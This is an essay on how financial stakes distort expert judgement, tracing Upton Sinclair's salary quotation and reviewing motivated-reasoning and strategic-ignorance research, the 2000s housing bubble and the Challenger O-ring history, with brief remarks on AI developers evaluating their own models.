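# How Vested Interests Distort Expert Judgement of Technology, and What This Means for AI Developers Who Assess Their Own Models

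## Sinclair's sentence and what it claims

A person or organisation has a vested interest in a question when they gain if other people accept a particular answer. A drug company, for example, gains if doctors accept that its drug works. The people who know most about a technology often earn their living from it, so outsiders who want an expert opinion may have to get it from someone with a stake. AI developers currently test their own models, judge how dangerous those models are, and publicise the results.

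Discussions of this problem often begin with a remark by the American novelist Upton Sinclair about salaries and understanding. Critics have recently applied it to AI developers too. People use the remark to make at least four different accusations, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Where the sentence comes from

Sinclair (1878–1968) became famous in 1906 with *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meatpacking industry. In 1934, after decades as a Socialist, he won the Democratic nomination for governor of California with a plan called End Poverty in California (EPIC). Under its core proposal, the state would take over idle factories and vacant farmland and settle its 700,000 unemployed in cooperative colonies, which would exchange their products without cash (Gregory, 1994). The plan would also replace sales taxes with steeply graduated taxes on income and property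 and offer pensions of $50 a month. Time magazine reported that the pensions would go to widows with dependent children, invalids, and needy people over sixty who had lived in California for three years.

Sinclair lost in November by 879,537 votes to 1,138,620 and wrote a book about it in three weeks, which more than fifty newspapers ran as a daily serial. In it he recalled telling his campaign audiences, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traces those words to the instalment in the Oakland Tribune of 11 December 1934. O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes the same words from that day's San Francisco Chronicle. Farrar & Rinehart published the full book as *I, Candidate for Governor* (1935), with the line in chapter 20. The earliest known printing therefore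 came five weeks after the vote, and the evidence that Sinclair used the line during the campaign is his own recollection.

He aimed it at the editors and publishers of California's big newspapers, who were hostile to him and would not take his pensions and other reforms seriously. Gregory counts only two metropolitan dailies, the San Francisco News and the Los Angeles Illustrated Daily News, that gave Sinclair anything like reasonable coverage. Greg Mitchell, who wrote a history of the campaign, told WNYC Studios' *Upton Sinclair and the Modern Media Campaign* that Turner Catledge, a New York Times reporter, came to California and was amazed to find nothing about Sinclair in the Los Angeles Times except attacks. Sinclair had already offered an explanation in *The Brass Check*, his 1919 book on American journalism, where he argued that "our newspapers do not represent public interests, but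 private interests" (reprinted in Slate's *L.A. Weekly's New Owners Fired the Staff in Favor of Unpaid Contributors*, 2017).

Many people credit the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken instead. The commentator Christopher Matthews did so in 1989, in different words ("Never argue with a man whose job depends on not being convinced"), and the economist Paul Krugman did so in 1995, before switching to Sinclair in 2001. Quote Investigator found no support for the Mencken attribution, and the quotation collection WIST (2020) reports that the Matthews version does not appear in Mencken's work. Mencken was himself critical of Sinclair, and American Heritage quotes him writing in 1934 that Sinclair "has been swallowing quack cures for all the sorrows of mankind". The confusion lasted partly because the true source was hard to find. In *Ambivalence About Google*, Keyes (2009) says that he could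 not trace the line to Sinclair while compiling a book of checked quotations, and doubted that Sinclair had said it. A later search of scanned books found it in seconds.

Others expressed the idea before Sinclair. Quote Investigator quotes an 1893 newspaper piece by the populist politician William Jennings Bryan, who thought it useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on a financial interest and wrote that "the only way to deal with him is to outvote him". It also quotes a 1922 passage by the English writer C. E. M. Joad, in which a character complains that a parson cannot risk letting an agnostic refute him, and that doctors dislike psychoanalysis because its success would make them superfluous. The stake does not have to be money. Improbable Research's *Not Understanding* (2011) presents Sinclair's line alongside a variant by the literary scholar Michael Bérubé that replaces the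 salary with "tribal identity".

### Four readings

Taken literally, Sinclair's remark is about a man who fails to understand. But Sinclair's own illustrations often show something different. In *I, Candidate for Governor* he describes "Depression Island", a comic play he wrote for the campaign, in which three castaways live happily until one of them, Crunk, wins ownership of the island by gambling. Another castaway, Abie, sees through the arrangement at once and urges the third, Bing, to help him take the island back. Later Crunk starts a newspaper and hires Abie to write editorials telling Bing that God ordained the social system. Abie still understands the arrangement, but he writes the opposite because Crunk pays him to.

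The newspapers' conduct in the real campaign looks at least partly like that too. As Gregory tells it, the press kept fairly quiet during the Democratic primary because it suspected that Sinclair would be easier to beat than a moderate, and it attacked only once his huge primary vote made him a likely winner. The plan had not become harder to understand in the meantime. (A likely governor is also bigger news than a long shot, so the timing is suggestive and no more.)

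The same book also describes a different mechanism, in which people with money decline to fund a message and nobody has to lie or misunderstand anything. Sinclair wanted to film "Depression Island", but he reports that the picture producers refused any story critical of the profit system. He tried to borrow $3,500 from rich acquaintances and got pledges of $1,700, but $500 of that was withdrawn within days, and the film did not get made.

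So an expert with a stake may understand the truth and lie about it, come to sincerely believe what benefits him, or avoid finding out the truth. Or he may be honest and unbiased by his pay, while the people who would have said something else never got the job or the grant.

An invented example shows why it matters which of these is happening. A firm sells a home battery, and one of its engineers has to rate the fire risk. She signs a statement that the risk in normal use is low, but it is actually high.

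Suppose first that she is lying. She has watched the cells catch fire in a hot room and thinks the product is dangerous, but she signs to keep her job. She knows that what she signs is false, and there is probably evidence of this in a test log or an email. Penalties for false statements can work here, and so can protecting colleagues who report her and giving inspectors the right to read the firm's files.

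Now suppose she has seen the same fire but explains it away by deciding that the laboratory overcharged the cells and real customers would not. If the cells had survived, she would not have looked for faults in the test. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. She believes her own conclusion, so the threat of punishment does little, because she does not think she is doing anything wrong. It would help more to set the pass mark and the test conditions before anyone sees a result, or to have someone rate the battery without knowing whose it is.

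In the version where she avoids finding out, there was no fire because she never ordered the hot-room test. She suspects the result would be bad, and she knows that a bad result on file would oblige the firm to delay the launch. Her report that the firm has "no evidence" of a fire risk is true, and inspectors who read every document will find none. The remedy has to be a duty to run the test and publish the result, or a rule that makes the firm liable for what it should have known.

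In the last version, the engineer's only fault is that she is mistaken. She has believed for twenty years, since long before this firm existed, that hot-room tests are unrealistic. The firm interviewed ten engineers, seven of whom would have insisted on the test, and hired one of the other three. Her salary changed nobody's mind, but the public hears only her confident expert verdict, even though her profession leans seven to three the other way. It would be unjust to punish her and useless to train her to notice her own biases. It would help if someone other than the firm chose the assessor, or if the firm had to disclose whom else it asked.

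The signed statement is the same in every case, so a reader who has only the statement cannot tell the cases apart, and a regulator who guesses wrong will waste effort on a remedy that doesn't work. The cases also overlap in practice. A firm can hire an optimist whose pay then keeps her optimistic, and a person who declines to look usually suspects what they would find.

### Interest, conflict and capture

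Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge impartially and a vested interest in the outcome, whether or not that interest distorts their judgement. Capture is a lasting state in which the experts or officials whose job is to judge an industry come to serve its interests. People use these terms loosely, and arguments about experts often become heated because people hear "you have a conflict of interest" as "you are corrupt".

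A story from Sinclair's campaign pamphlet, preserved in the Social Security Administration's *The EPIC Plan*, helps distinguish vested interest, conflict of interest and capture. A cooperative of unemployed people in South Los Angeles repaired some old machinery, baked several thousand loaves a day, and traded them for vegetables that another group grew outside the city. Commercial bakeries and produce merchants objected, and relief officials cut off the petrol for the truck that carried the goods. The bakeries had a vested interest, since every bartered loaf was one they did not sell. They had no conflict of interest, because nobody expected them to judge the matter impartially. The officials, however, had a duty to the unemployed. Sinclair alleged that the state's politicians had come to depend on relief money and that the cooperatives threatened it. If he was right, the politicians the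 officials answered to had a conflict of interest, and would have had one even if the truck had kept running. It would be capture only if the relief office sided with the bakeries year after year, whoever worked there.

A person's interest can also favor a position one would not expect. Sinclair proposed to rent struggling factories at a price that would cover the owners' overheads. By his account, when a friend put the offer to a large California manufacturer, the man answered, "My God, try me!" Which position an interest favors depends on what the particular person would gain, and knowing that someone is a capitalist or works in the industry may not be enough to tell.

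### Why technical subjects are exposed

Bryan's advice to outvote the interested man works when the question goes to a vote and the voters can form their own view. Californians in 1934 knew what unemployment looked like, and EPIC had its own weekly newspaper to counter the Los Angeles Times. Almost no battery buyer can form their own view of the engineer's claim, because checking it takes a laboratory, a stock of batteries to destroy and several years of training. The buyer will probably never learn whether the rating was right unless the battery starts a house fire.

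Ambiguous evidence makes this distortion worse, because people can favour the conclusion they prefer without falsifying anything. Engineers can settle what a battery weighs by putting it on a scale. Measured fire risk, however, depends on choices about temperature, age of the cells, number of charges and what counts as normal use, and competent engineers disagree about all of them. Suppose there are five defensible ways to run the test, that an unsafe battery has a one-in-five chance of passing each, and that the results are independent. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An engineer who chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore report a pass for an unsafe battery about two times in three without reporting a single false number.

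The people who understand a new battery best are the ones who designed it, and they work for the firm developing it. Outsiders need samples, data and explanations to catch up, and must usually ask the firm for them. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove much of the bias but also a good deal of the competence, so ignoring interested experts is rarely workable for a new technology.

### What would test the claim

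When an expert with a stake in a question gives a welcome answer, that proves very little, because welcome answers are sometimes true. To show that the stake influenced the answer, we need some way of knowing what the expert would or should have said without it.

The most direct way to test Sinclair's claim is to use questions with a known right answer. For example, engineers could rate the fire risk of a hundred batteries, and their ratings could be compared with a register of which ones later burned. Everyone makes mistakes about fire risk because it is hard to judge, so the errors would support the claim only if they tended to favour the employer. Even then, pay might not be the cause, because designers may be overconfident about whatever they design, whether or not they are paid.

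Randomly assigning the stake makes it possible to test whether the stake causes a difference in judgement. An experimenter shows everyone the same evidence and decides by lot who earns money if a particular answer prevails. Because chance has made the groups alike in skill and outlook, a systematic difference in their verdicts must come from the stake. The test is not very realistic, since a few dollars for an afternoon is a much smaller stake than a career. Drawing lots also removes the process by which a firm picks the engineer who already agrees with it, so even if the experiment finds that money has no effect on belief, selection may still be distorting the industry's published advice.

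Comparing interested experts with judges who lack the stake can detect selection as well as the other distortions, because it takes the interested experts as the market supplies them. For example, one could compare the firm's ratings with those of a laboratory that earns the same fee whatever it reports. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and the outsiders may know less.

Sinclair's own case does rather badly on this kind of comparison. He asked his audiences who but a lunatic or a hireling would question production for use. According to Gregory, most economists did, including many on the left, and orthodox Socialists also called the scheme unworkable. They asked how the state would finance enterprises for half a million workers and what would stop private capital from leaving. During the campaign Sinclair himself proposed renting factories instead of seizing them, and he dropped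 the special currency and the cost estimate. Gregory thinks he did so partly for political reasons and probably partly because he had second thoughts. The editors were therefore in respectable company on the colonies, but they look short-sighted on the pensions, which Gregory counts among the parts of the plan that later seemed sensible. They drew the same salaries in both cases, so knowing who paid them would not have told a reader which of their objections was stronger.

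The disinterested judges have to be chosen, on grounds both sides accept, before anyone knows what they will say. If critics can be disqualified for their salaries after they disagree, no comparison can ever count against the claim. Sinclair, who had already written an exposé of the universities, *The Goose-Step*, could have replied that the economists were on a payroll too.

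## How a financial stake changes what a person believes

The engineer saw a battery burn and decided that the laboratory must have overcharged it, and she believes her own report. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of psychology experiments to explain how this happens. Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find enough support for it. But what they want to believe influences which facts and rules come to mind, and they don't notice.

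### From a wish to a belief

A financial stake can begin to change what a person believes by shaping the question she asks herself. An engineer who hopes a battery is safe asks "Is it safe?", and people who test an idea mostly look for evidence that fits it. Kunda describes an experiment in which participants read a long account of someone's behaviour and judged some days later whether that person would suit a particular job. Participants tended to report extraverted behaviour if the job called for an extravert, and introverted behaviour if it called for an introvert. Nobody in the experiment stood to gain from either answer, so the wording of the question was enough to bias the search for evidence.

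Wanting a particular answer also affects which memories people recall. Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them faster. Most people have memories of both kinds, so the participants didn't need to invent any.

Another experiment, using a history quiz, comes closer to a commercial rivalry. Everyone saw the same man get a perfect score on some sample questions. Participants who expected him to be their partner in the coming game rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him. Those expecting to play against him also came to see the quiz differently, thinking that the average student would do well at it and that luck mattered a lot.

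People also hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard of proof. Sherman and Kunda had people read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine speeds up the disease, which is bad news for heavy coffee drinkers. Others read that it slows the disease, which is mildly unwelcome to people who have given up coffee. Readers who disliked the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods, including the sample size, as less sound. Anyone who saw only their comments would have taken them for ordinary scientific objections.

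Those objections may even be right. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people typically forget to consider how few of the city's cabs are green. Asking participants to answer as the green company's lawyer led them to take this proportion into account, which is statistically correct. So an argument isn't bad just because an interested expert went looking for it, but nobody has looked for the arguments on the other side.

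Kunda found limits to the bias in almost every experiment. The unhappy coffee drinkers could still tell a study's strong parts from its weak ones, and the quiz player's future opponents still rated him above average. How far people can bias their judgement seems to depend on how much information they have to work with. In one study, people who expected to date one of three others watched a recorded discussion among the three, and liked their future date better than the other two. In another study, which supplied only trivia such as favourite foods and colours, white men who expected to date a white woman did not rate her any higher. Kunda thought they had too little information to justify a higher rating.

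Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found something similar among people bargaining over a wage. Their ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the bias was stronger when they had more background information. This casts doubt on the idea that expertise protects against bias, because experts have the most background information. Kunda cautioned, however, that most of the evidence that people's wishes bias how they search their memory is indirect, and she called the case for this mechanism "by no means ironclad".

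### A model of the trade-off

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat a belief as something that brings its holder benefits and also has costs. The model below is only an illustration in that spirit, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a person's evidence supports a claim with probability p. She gains w for each unit of confidence she has in the claim, and she pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance between her belief b and the evidence. She ends up with the belief that maximises

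w·b − (c/2)(b − p)²

where c is a measure of how hard it is for her to depart from the evidence. Raising b slightly brings a gain of w and an extra cost of c(b − p). The best belief is the one at which these are equal, which gives

b = p + w/c

with a cap at 1, since no probability can be higher.

Suppose the engineer's evidence makes it 60% likely that the battery is safe (p = 0.6), and that w = 0.2 and c = 1. She will then be 80% confident that it is safe. If c doubles to 2, her confidence falls to 70%, so the distortion halves even though her stake is the same. If c falls to 0.5, she is certain. The formula is shorthand for an outcome that engineers reach without calculating it, by searching for and scrutinising evidence, as Kunda describes, until the case looks good enough.

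Here w is what she gains from *believing* the claim, beyond whatever she gains from saying it, so it is not the same as her salary. Someone who can lie comfortably and get away with it has little use for sincere belief, so her w is close to zero however much the firm pays her. In a classic experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had people do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. *Self-Persuasion*, a study of competitive debaters by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), lists the results alongside those of similar experiments. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who got $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who got no money, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas people who had lied for $1 felt foolish unless they believed the task had been enjoyable. Each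 comparison involved only 40 people, too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a larger payment can produce more lying and less self-deception.

Ambiguous evidence lowers c because it makes a defensible case easier to build. Dunning and two colleagues found that people overrate themselves more on vague traits such as sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves, than on precise ones. They did so less when the experimenters gave them a specific definition. For the battery, c is large for the weight and small for the fire risk. A written standard for what counts as normal use would raise c for the fire risk.

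Being personally at risk from an error should raise c as well. If the engineer is going to install the battery under her own stairs, a comfortable mistake could burn her house down. But this effect is less certain than the algebra makes it look. Kunda suspected that people who would suffer badly from being wrong may just work harder to justify the belief they want, and in 1990 nobody had properly tested this. In one of her experiments, participants read an article about the dangers of caffeine to women. Women who drank a lot of coffee had the most to lose from a mistake, yet they doubted the article more than other women did, though only when it described the danger as serious.

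### Learning of the stake before or after the evidence

If a stake works by changing how people read the evidence, it should matter whether they know about the stake as they read. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Participants were paired as plaintiff and defendant and tried to agree on a settlement. They also said what settlement they thought was fair and predicted what a judge would award, and were offered money for accurate predictions. Some learned which side they were on before they read the case file, and others only afterwards.

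Pairs who knew their side while reading the case file were about $26,000 further apart on what a fair settlement would be, and about $25,500 further apart in their predictions of the judge's award, than pairs who learned it afterwards, according to figures from Schwardmann and colleagues for a sample of 94. Both effects are around one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. The pairs who knew their side first also failed to settle more often. Posturing doesn't easily explain this, because everyone had read the same file and knew their side by the time the bargaining began, so everyone had the same reason to bluff. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

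Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Their results largely matched the original, although Schwardmann and colleagues put the average effect at about half the original size.

Gneezy and colleagues, in *Bribing the Self* (2020), applied the same idea to financial advice. Online workers acted as advisers and could earn a commission by recommending a particular investment. Some learned about the commission before they reviewed the investments, and others afterwards. The same compilation reports a sample of 900 and a difference of 34 percentage points between the two groups in how many advisers believed the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. An adviser who hears about the commission first can find reasons to like the product, while one who has already judged it worse must knowingly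 give bad advice to earn the money.

The advisers earned nothing for stating that belief honestly, so some of them may have claimed it to look better. A smaller experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), with 99 participants, addressed this problem by having advisers choose an investment for themselves. Those who had been able to earn a commission on a product were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it with real money at stake. They are unlikely to have done so just to look better.

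A salaried expert nearly always resembles the people who heard about the stake first. She knows who employs her before she opens the file.

### Debaters who argue a side by lot

Laboratory participants are mostly amateurs, and practised professionals might do better. In a study published in the American Economic Review in 2022, Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 skilled hobby debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. Debaters at these competitions are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion and have 15 minutes to prepare.

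The researchers asked debaters about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, which separates confidence in the case from confidence in their own talent.

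Before the debaters knew the motion, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited it. Confidence in the case differed by about 6 points. The researchers also had debaters divide money between charities, some connected with the motion, and found no clear effect on how they divided it before the debate. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed only to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had widened to about 8.

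These effects are about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour striking results and that laboratory researchers may pick topics that leave plenty of room for bias. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about facts but were no less biased in their confidence. The expert adjudicators, who had no side to argue, predicted that the bias would occur, so a bias can persist in a community even when some of its members know about it.

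The study also gives some reason to think that w is above zero for people who persuade for a living. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they drew got higher scores. If sincere advocates are more convincing, an engineer's belief in the battery benefits both her and her firm. However, debaters compete for status and nobody pays them to believe anything, so applying this result from a 15-minute role to a 15-year career is an extrapolation. A career might produce a much larger bias, but the expert might also learn things about the product that make her more accurate.

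At the two online competitions, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. In the model, the larger prize should raise c and shrink the bias. They found no sign of this for factual beliefs. Overconfidence fell, but the drop could easily have been chance. I suspect the debaters already thought they were being accurate, in which case a larger prize would not have led them to do anything differently.

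Appeals to fairness fail in much the same way. In an experiment in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgements still leaned towards the side they represented. In an experiment that Kunda reports, telling people to be unbiased did nothing to stop them judging unwelcome research more harshly, but asking how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result eliminated the difference. According to Spamann (2024), writing down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating had a similar effect on bargainers. These last two instructions change which reasons people look for, because a person who has just listed three faults in her case can't easily overlook them.

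### What the bankers did with their own houses

None of this shows how often interested experts are sincere outside an experiment. The American housing crash of 2007–2008 gave researchers an unusual chance to check. In the years before the crash, banks bundled home loans into bonds and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. Many people later assumed that the managers who ran it knew house prices would fall and kept selling because the bonuses were good.

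*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how mid-level securitisation managers bought and sold their own homes. A manager who privately expected a crash had good reason to sell, to move somewhere cheaper, or at least to avoid buying a second home. The study compared the managers' transactions with those of lawyers and of financial analysts who worked on other industries. On average, the managers neither timed the market nor behaved cautiously between 2004 and 2006, and some groups increased their exposure to housing especially aggressively.

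This counts strongly against the idea that the typical manager was lying. People may lie to protect a bonus, but they rarely buy an expensive house just to make the lie more convincing. It is weaker evidence about any individual, because someone who expects prices to fall may still keep their home for other reasons, such as their children's school. It also doesn't show that senior executives were honest, because the study did not cover them.

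The managers stood to lose their own money if they were wrong about house prices, but this did not make them noticeably warier than the lawyers. An outsider who sees that an expert has put her savings into her own product can reasonably conclude that she means what she says, but not that she is right.

### Could the bias be rational?

Much of this research faces a serious objection. People who held different beliefs before seeing the same evidence *should* react to it differently, because it is sensible to be suspicious of a surprising result. What looks like wishful thinking may just be this reasonable suspicion.

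Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the battery is safe, because she has seen three years of earlier tests, while an outsider is only 50% sure. Both know that the laboratory botches one test in five and that a botched test always ends in a fire. A properly run test burns every unsafe battery and no safe one. Before the test, the engineer put the probability of a fire at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the battery burns, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives her a 0.2/0.28, or 71%, chance that the laboratory botched the test. For the outsider, the chance is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. After the fire, the engineer should still be 64% sure that the battery is safe and the outsider only 17%, although neither has reasoned badly.

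Critics made this kind of argument against the whole field in the 1970s, and Kunda conceded that it applies to many well-known studies. Smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less convincing than non-smokers did, but they may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each criticised the study that contradicted them, but each side may have found that study less plausible. Studies of people at work have a related problem. Lawyers tend to make predictions that favour their own client's side, but, as Spamann notes, they have some choice about which side to work for.

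The same objection applies to the housing study. It shows that the managers' optimism was sincere, but not what caused it. Their bonuses may have distorted their judgement. But optimists may also have been more likely to go into securitisation, or the managers may have drawn a reasonable-looking conclusion from years of rising prices, as many people without bonuses did.

The experiments with bargainers, advisers and debaters give much better evidence, because the experimenters or organisers controlled who had which stake and when they learned of it. The debaters were assigned to sides by lot, and both sides started out with the same beliefs. A bargainer who is told to play the plaintiff learns nothing from that about who caused the collision. Both groups of advisers eventually had the same facts about the investments and the commission. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever order the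 facts arrive in, so a difference that depends on the order can't come from rational updating on those facts.

Schwardmann and colleagues find that one-sided preparation accounts for some of the effect. The debaters spent their 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side, so those on opposite sides had different evidence by the time they answered the survey. But a rational debater would allow for having looked for arguments on only one side. She would also move back towards the other side after hearing its best arguments for an hour, which on the whole the debaters did not do.

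These experiments don't settle how much of the bias comes from wanting a particular answer. Kunda thought a motive might only determine which question people ask, and that their ordinary tendency to look for confirmation might then produce the bias. If so, an engineer asked to "show that the battery is safe" might be biased even if her pay didn't depend on what she found. Taking away a bonus for finding it safe would then help less than asking a colleague to show that the battery is dangerous.

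## How people and organisations avoid finding out

In one version of the battery story, the engineer never ordered the hot-room test because she suspected what it would show. Avoiding information because it would make a profitable choice harder to defend is called strategic ignorance. It differs from weighing evidence in a biased way, because she has no evidence to weigh. From the outside, she looks the same as an engineer who was busy or never thought of the test. Much of the research is therefore designed to tell these cases apart.

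### A button that costs nothing to press

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied strategic ignorance with a game. One player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. A second player has no say in the choice. In one version of the game, their interests conflict, because the second player gets $1 from A and $5 from B. In the other version, the second player's payoffs are swapped, so A is better for both. The chooser knows that the two versions are equally likely but not which one she is playing. She can find out for free by clicking a button.

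When a separate group played the conflicting version with all the payoffs visible, 74% gave up the dollar to choose the fair option. When players had to click to see the other person's payoffs, 44% never did. In the conflicting version, the share who chose the fair option fell to 37%, and everyone who hadn't looked took the $6.

Not looking gives players an excuse, because either option then gives the other person $3 on average, and taking the $6 seems to hurt nobody. But someone who would give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more has good reason to click, since half the time she will learn that taking the $6 is also better for the stranger. Only 26% of the informed group were selfish. If the two groups were alike, at least 18% of the players who had the button (44 minus 26) would have been fair if told, but did not look.

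Participants in Dana and colleagues' experiment had to click a button to see the payoffs, so some may have stayed ignorant only to avoid the effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the payoffs and one that didn't, so that either choice took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not know who had chosen what. Still, 53% opened the folder that didn't reveal the payoffs. The study had only 54 students, half of them choosers, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that people want an excuse in their own eyes as well as in other people's, a possibility Dana and colleagues had left open. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, object that nobody had stated the theory precisely enough to separate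 the fear of looking bad from guilt or from a change in what seems acceptable.

### Selfishness, inattention or an excuse

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pools 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of this experiment. When people could choose whether to see the information, 40% avoided it, and 39% of choices were generous, compared with 55% when people received it automatically. The rate of avoidance depends heavily on the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73% across fourteen published studies and lists several others that found no effect.

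Some of those who didn't look must have been people who would have been generous if told the payoffs. Selfish people might not look because the answer would not change what they do, and there were enough of them to account for everyone who didn't look, since 45% of the people who knew the payoffs chose selfishly. But if only selfish people had stayed ignorant, everyone else would have looked and chosen as before, and the share of generous choices would have stayed at 55% instead of falling.

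Inattention could explain that fall, because a generous person who overlooks the button will often take the $6. Linh Vu and Margarita Leib describe their test of this in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. If people missed the button purely by accident, those who clicked would be as generous as those who were told, but they were 7 points more generous. Vu and Leib conclude that ignorance is at least partly an excuse, though they can't rule out that some people failed to click unintentionally. But a mixture of selfish people who don't care and generous people who don't notice the button would also produce the 7-point gap, without anyone wanting an excuse.

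Experiments that vary whether ignorance is useful give better evidence that people avoid information deliberately. Grossman and Hua report that people readily click to see the information when not knowing would no longer excuse a selfish choice. If they were only inattentive, they should miss the button in this case too. Grossman and Hua also describe an experiment in which far fewer players stayed ignorant when they had to choose explicitly between looking and not looking, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. This suggests that a firm will find it harder to avoid a test that goes ahead unless someone cancels it than one that someone has to request.

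### When nobody decides not to look

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical essay on these experiments, points out that a person can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all her peers share it. An organisation can also stay ignorant without anyone in it avoiding information. Suppose the battery's designers assume that the reliability team will order a hot-room test. The reliability team tests only what the specification lists, and whoever wrote the specification copied it from an older battery that ran cooler. Nobody runs the hot-room test, so the firm has no evidence of a fire risk, even though everyone has done their job.

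The law can make this ignorance profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery has a 20% chance of being unsafe and would cost $10 million to fix. Lawsuits over an unsafe battery would cost $8 million if the firm didn't know about the danger, but $30 million if it had a bad test result on file. Without a test, the firm expects to pay 0.2 × 8 = $1.6 million. With a test, it would fix the battery after a bad result, so it expects to pay 0.2 × 10 = $2 million, even if the test is free. If the damages didn't depend on what was on file, a free test would never leave the firm worse off. If courts awarded $30 million because the firm should have known, skipping the test would cost an expected $6 million, and the firm would run it. An AI developer has a similar calculation to make before it fills gaps in its own risk evidence.

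### The seals on the Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, with two rubber O-rings to seal each joint, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the joint's history in *An Accident Rooted in History*.

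In a 1977 pressure test the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests of it. Engineers at Marshall were much more worried. In a January 1978 memo they called a correction "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". They sent another a year later, and the Commission found no reply to either. In 1980 a review committee asked for full-scale tests, including motor firings with the propellant as cold as 40°F. NASA answered that the tests it had already done or scheduled were enough.

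News of the damage also tended to stop partway up the organisation. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Nobody entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system or reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. By 1985 the damage had led to a formal constraint on launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that neither the shuttle programme manager nor the head of space flight knew the constraint existed. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problems.

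### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Commission and asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

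Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers were by far the most optimistic, as one would expect if a stake affects judgement, though they may also have known the engines better.

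Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. NASA officials excluded these failures because the rockets had carried no crew. They narrowed the question to crewed vehicles, for which, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0".

NASA's managers relied instead on the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have become only 56% confident in management's. Even with a risk of 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 38%. Feynman compared the argument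 from past success to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

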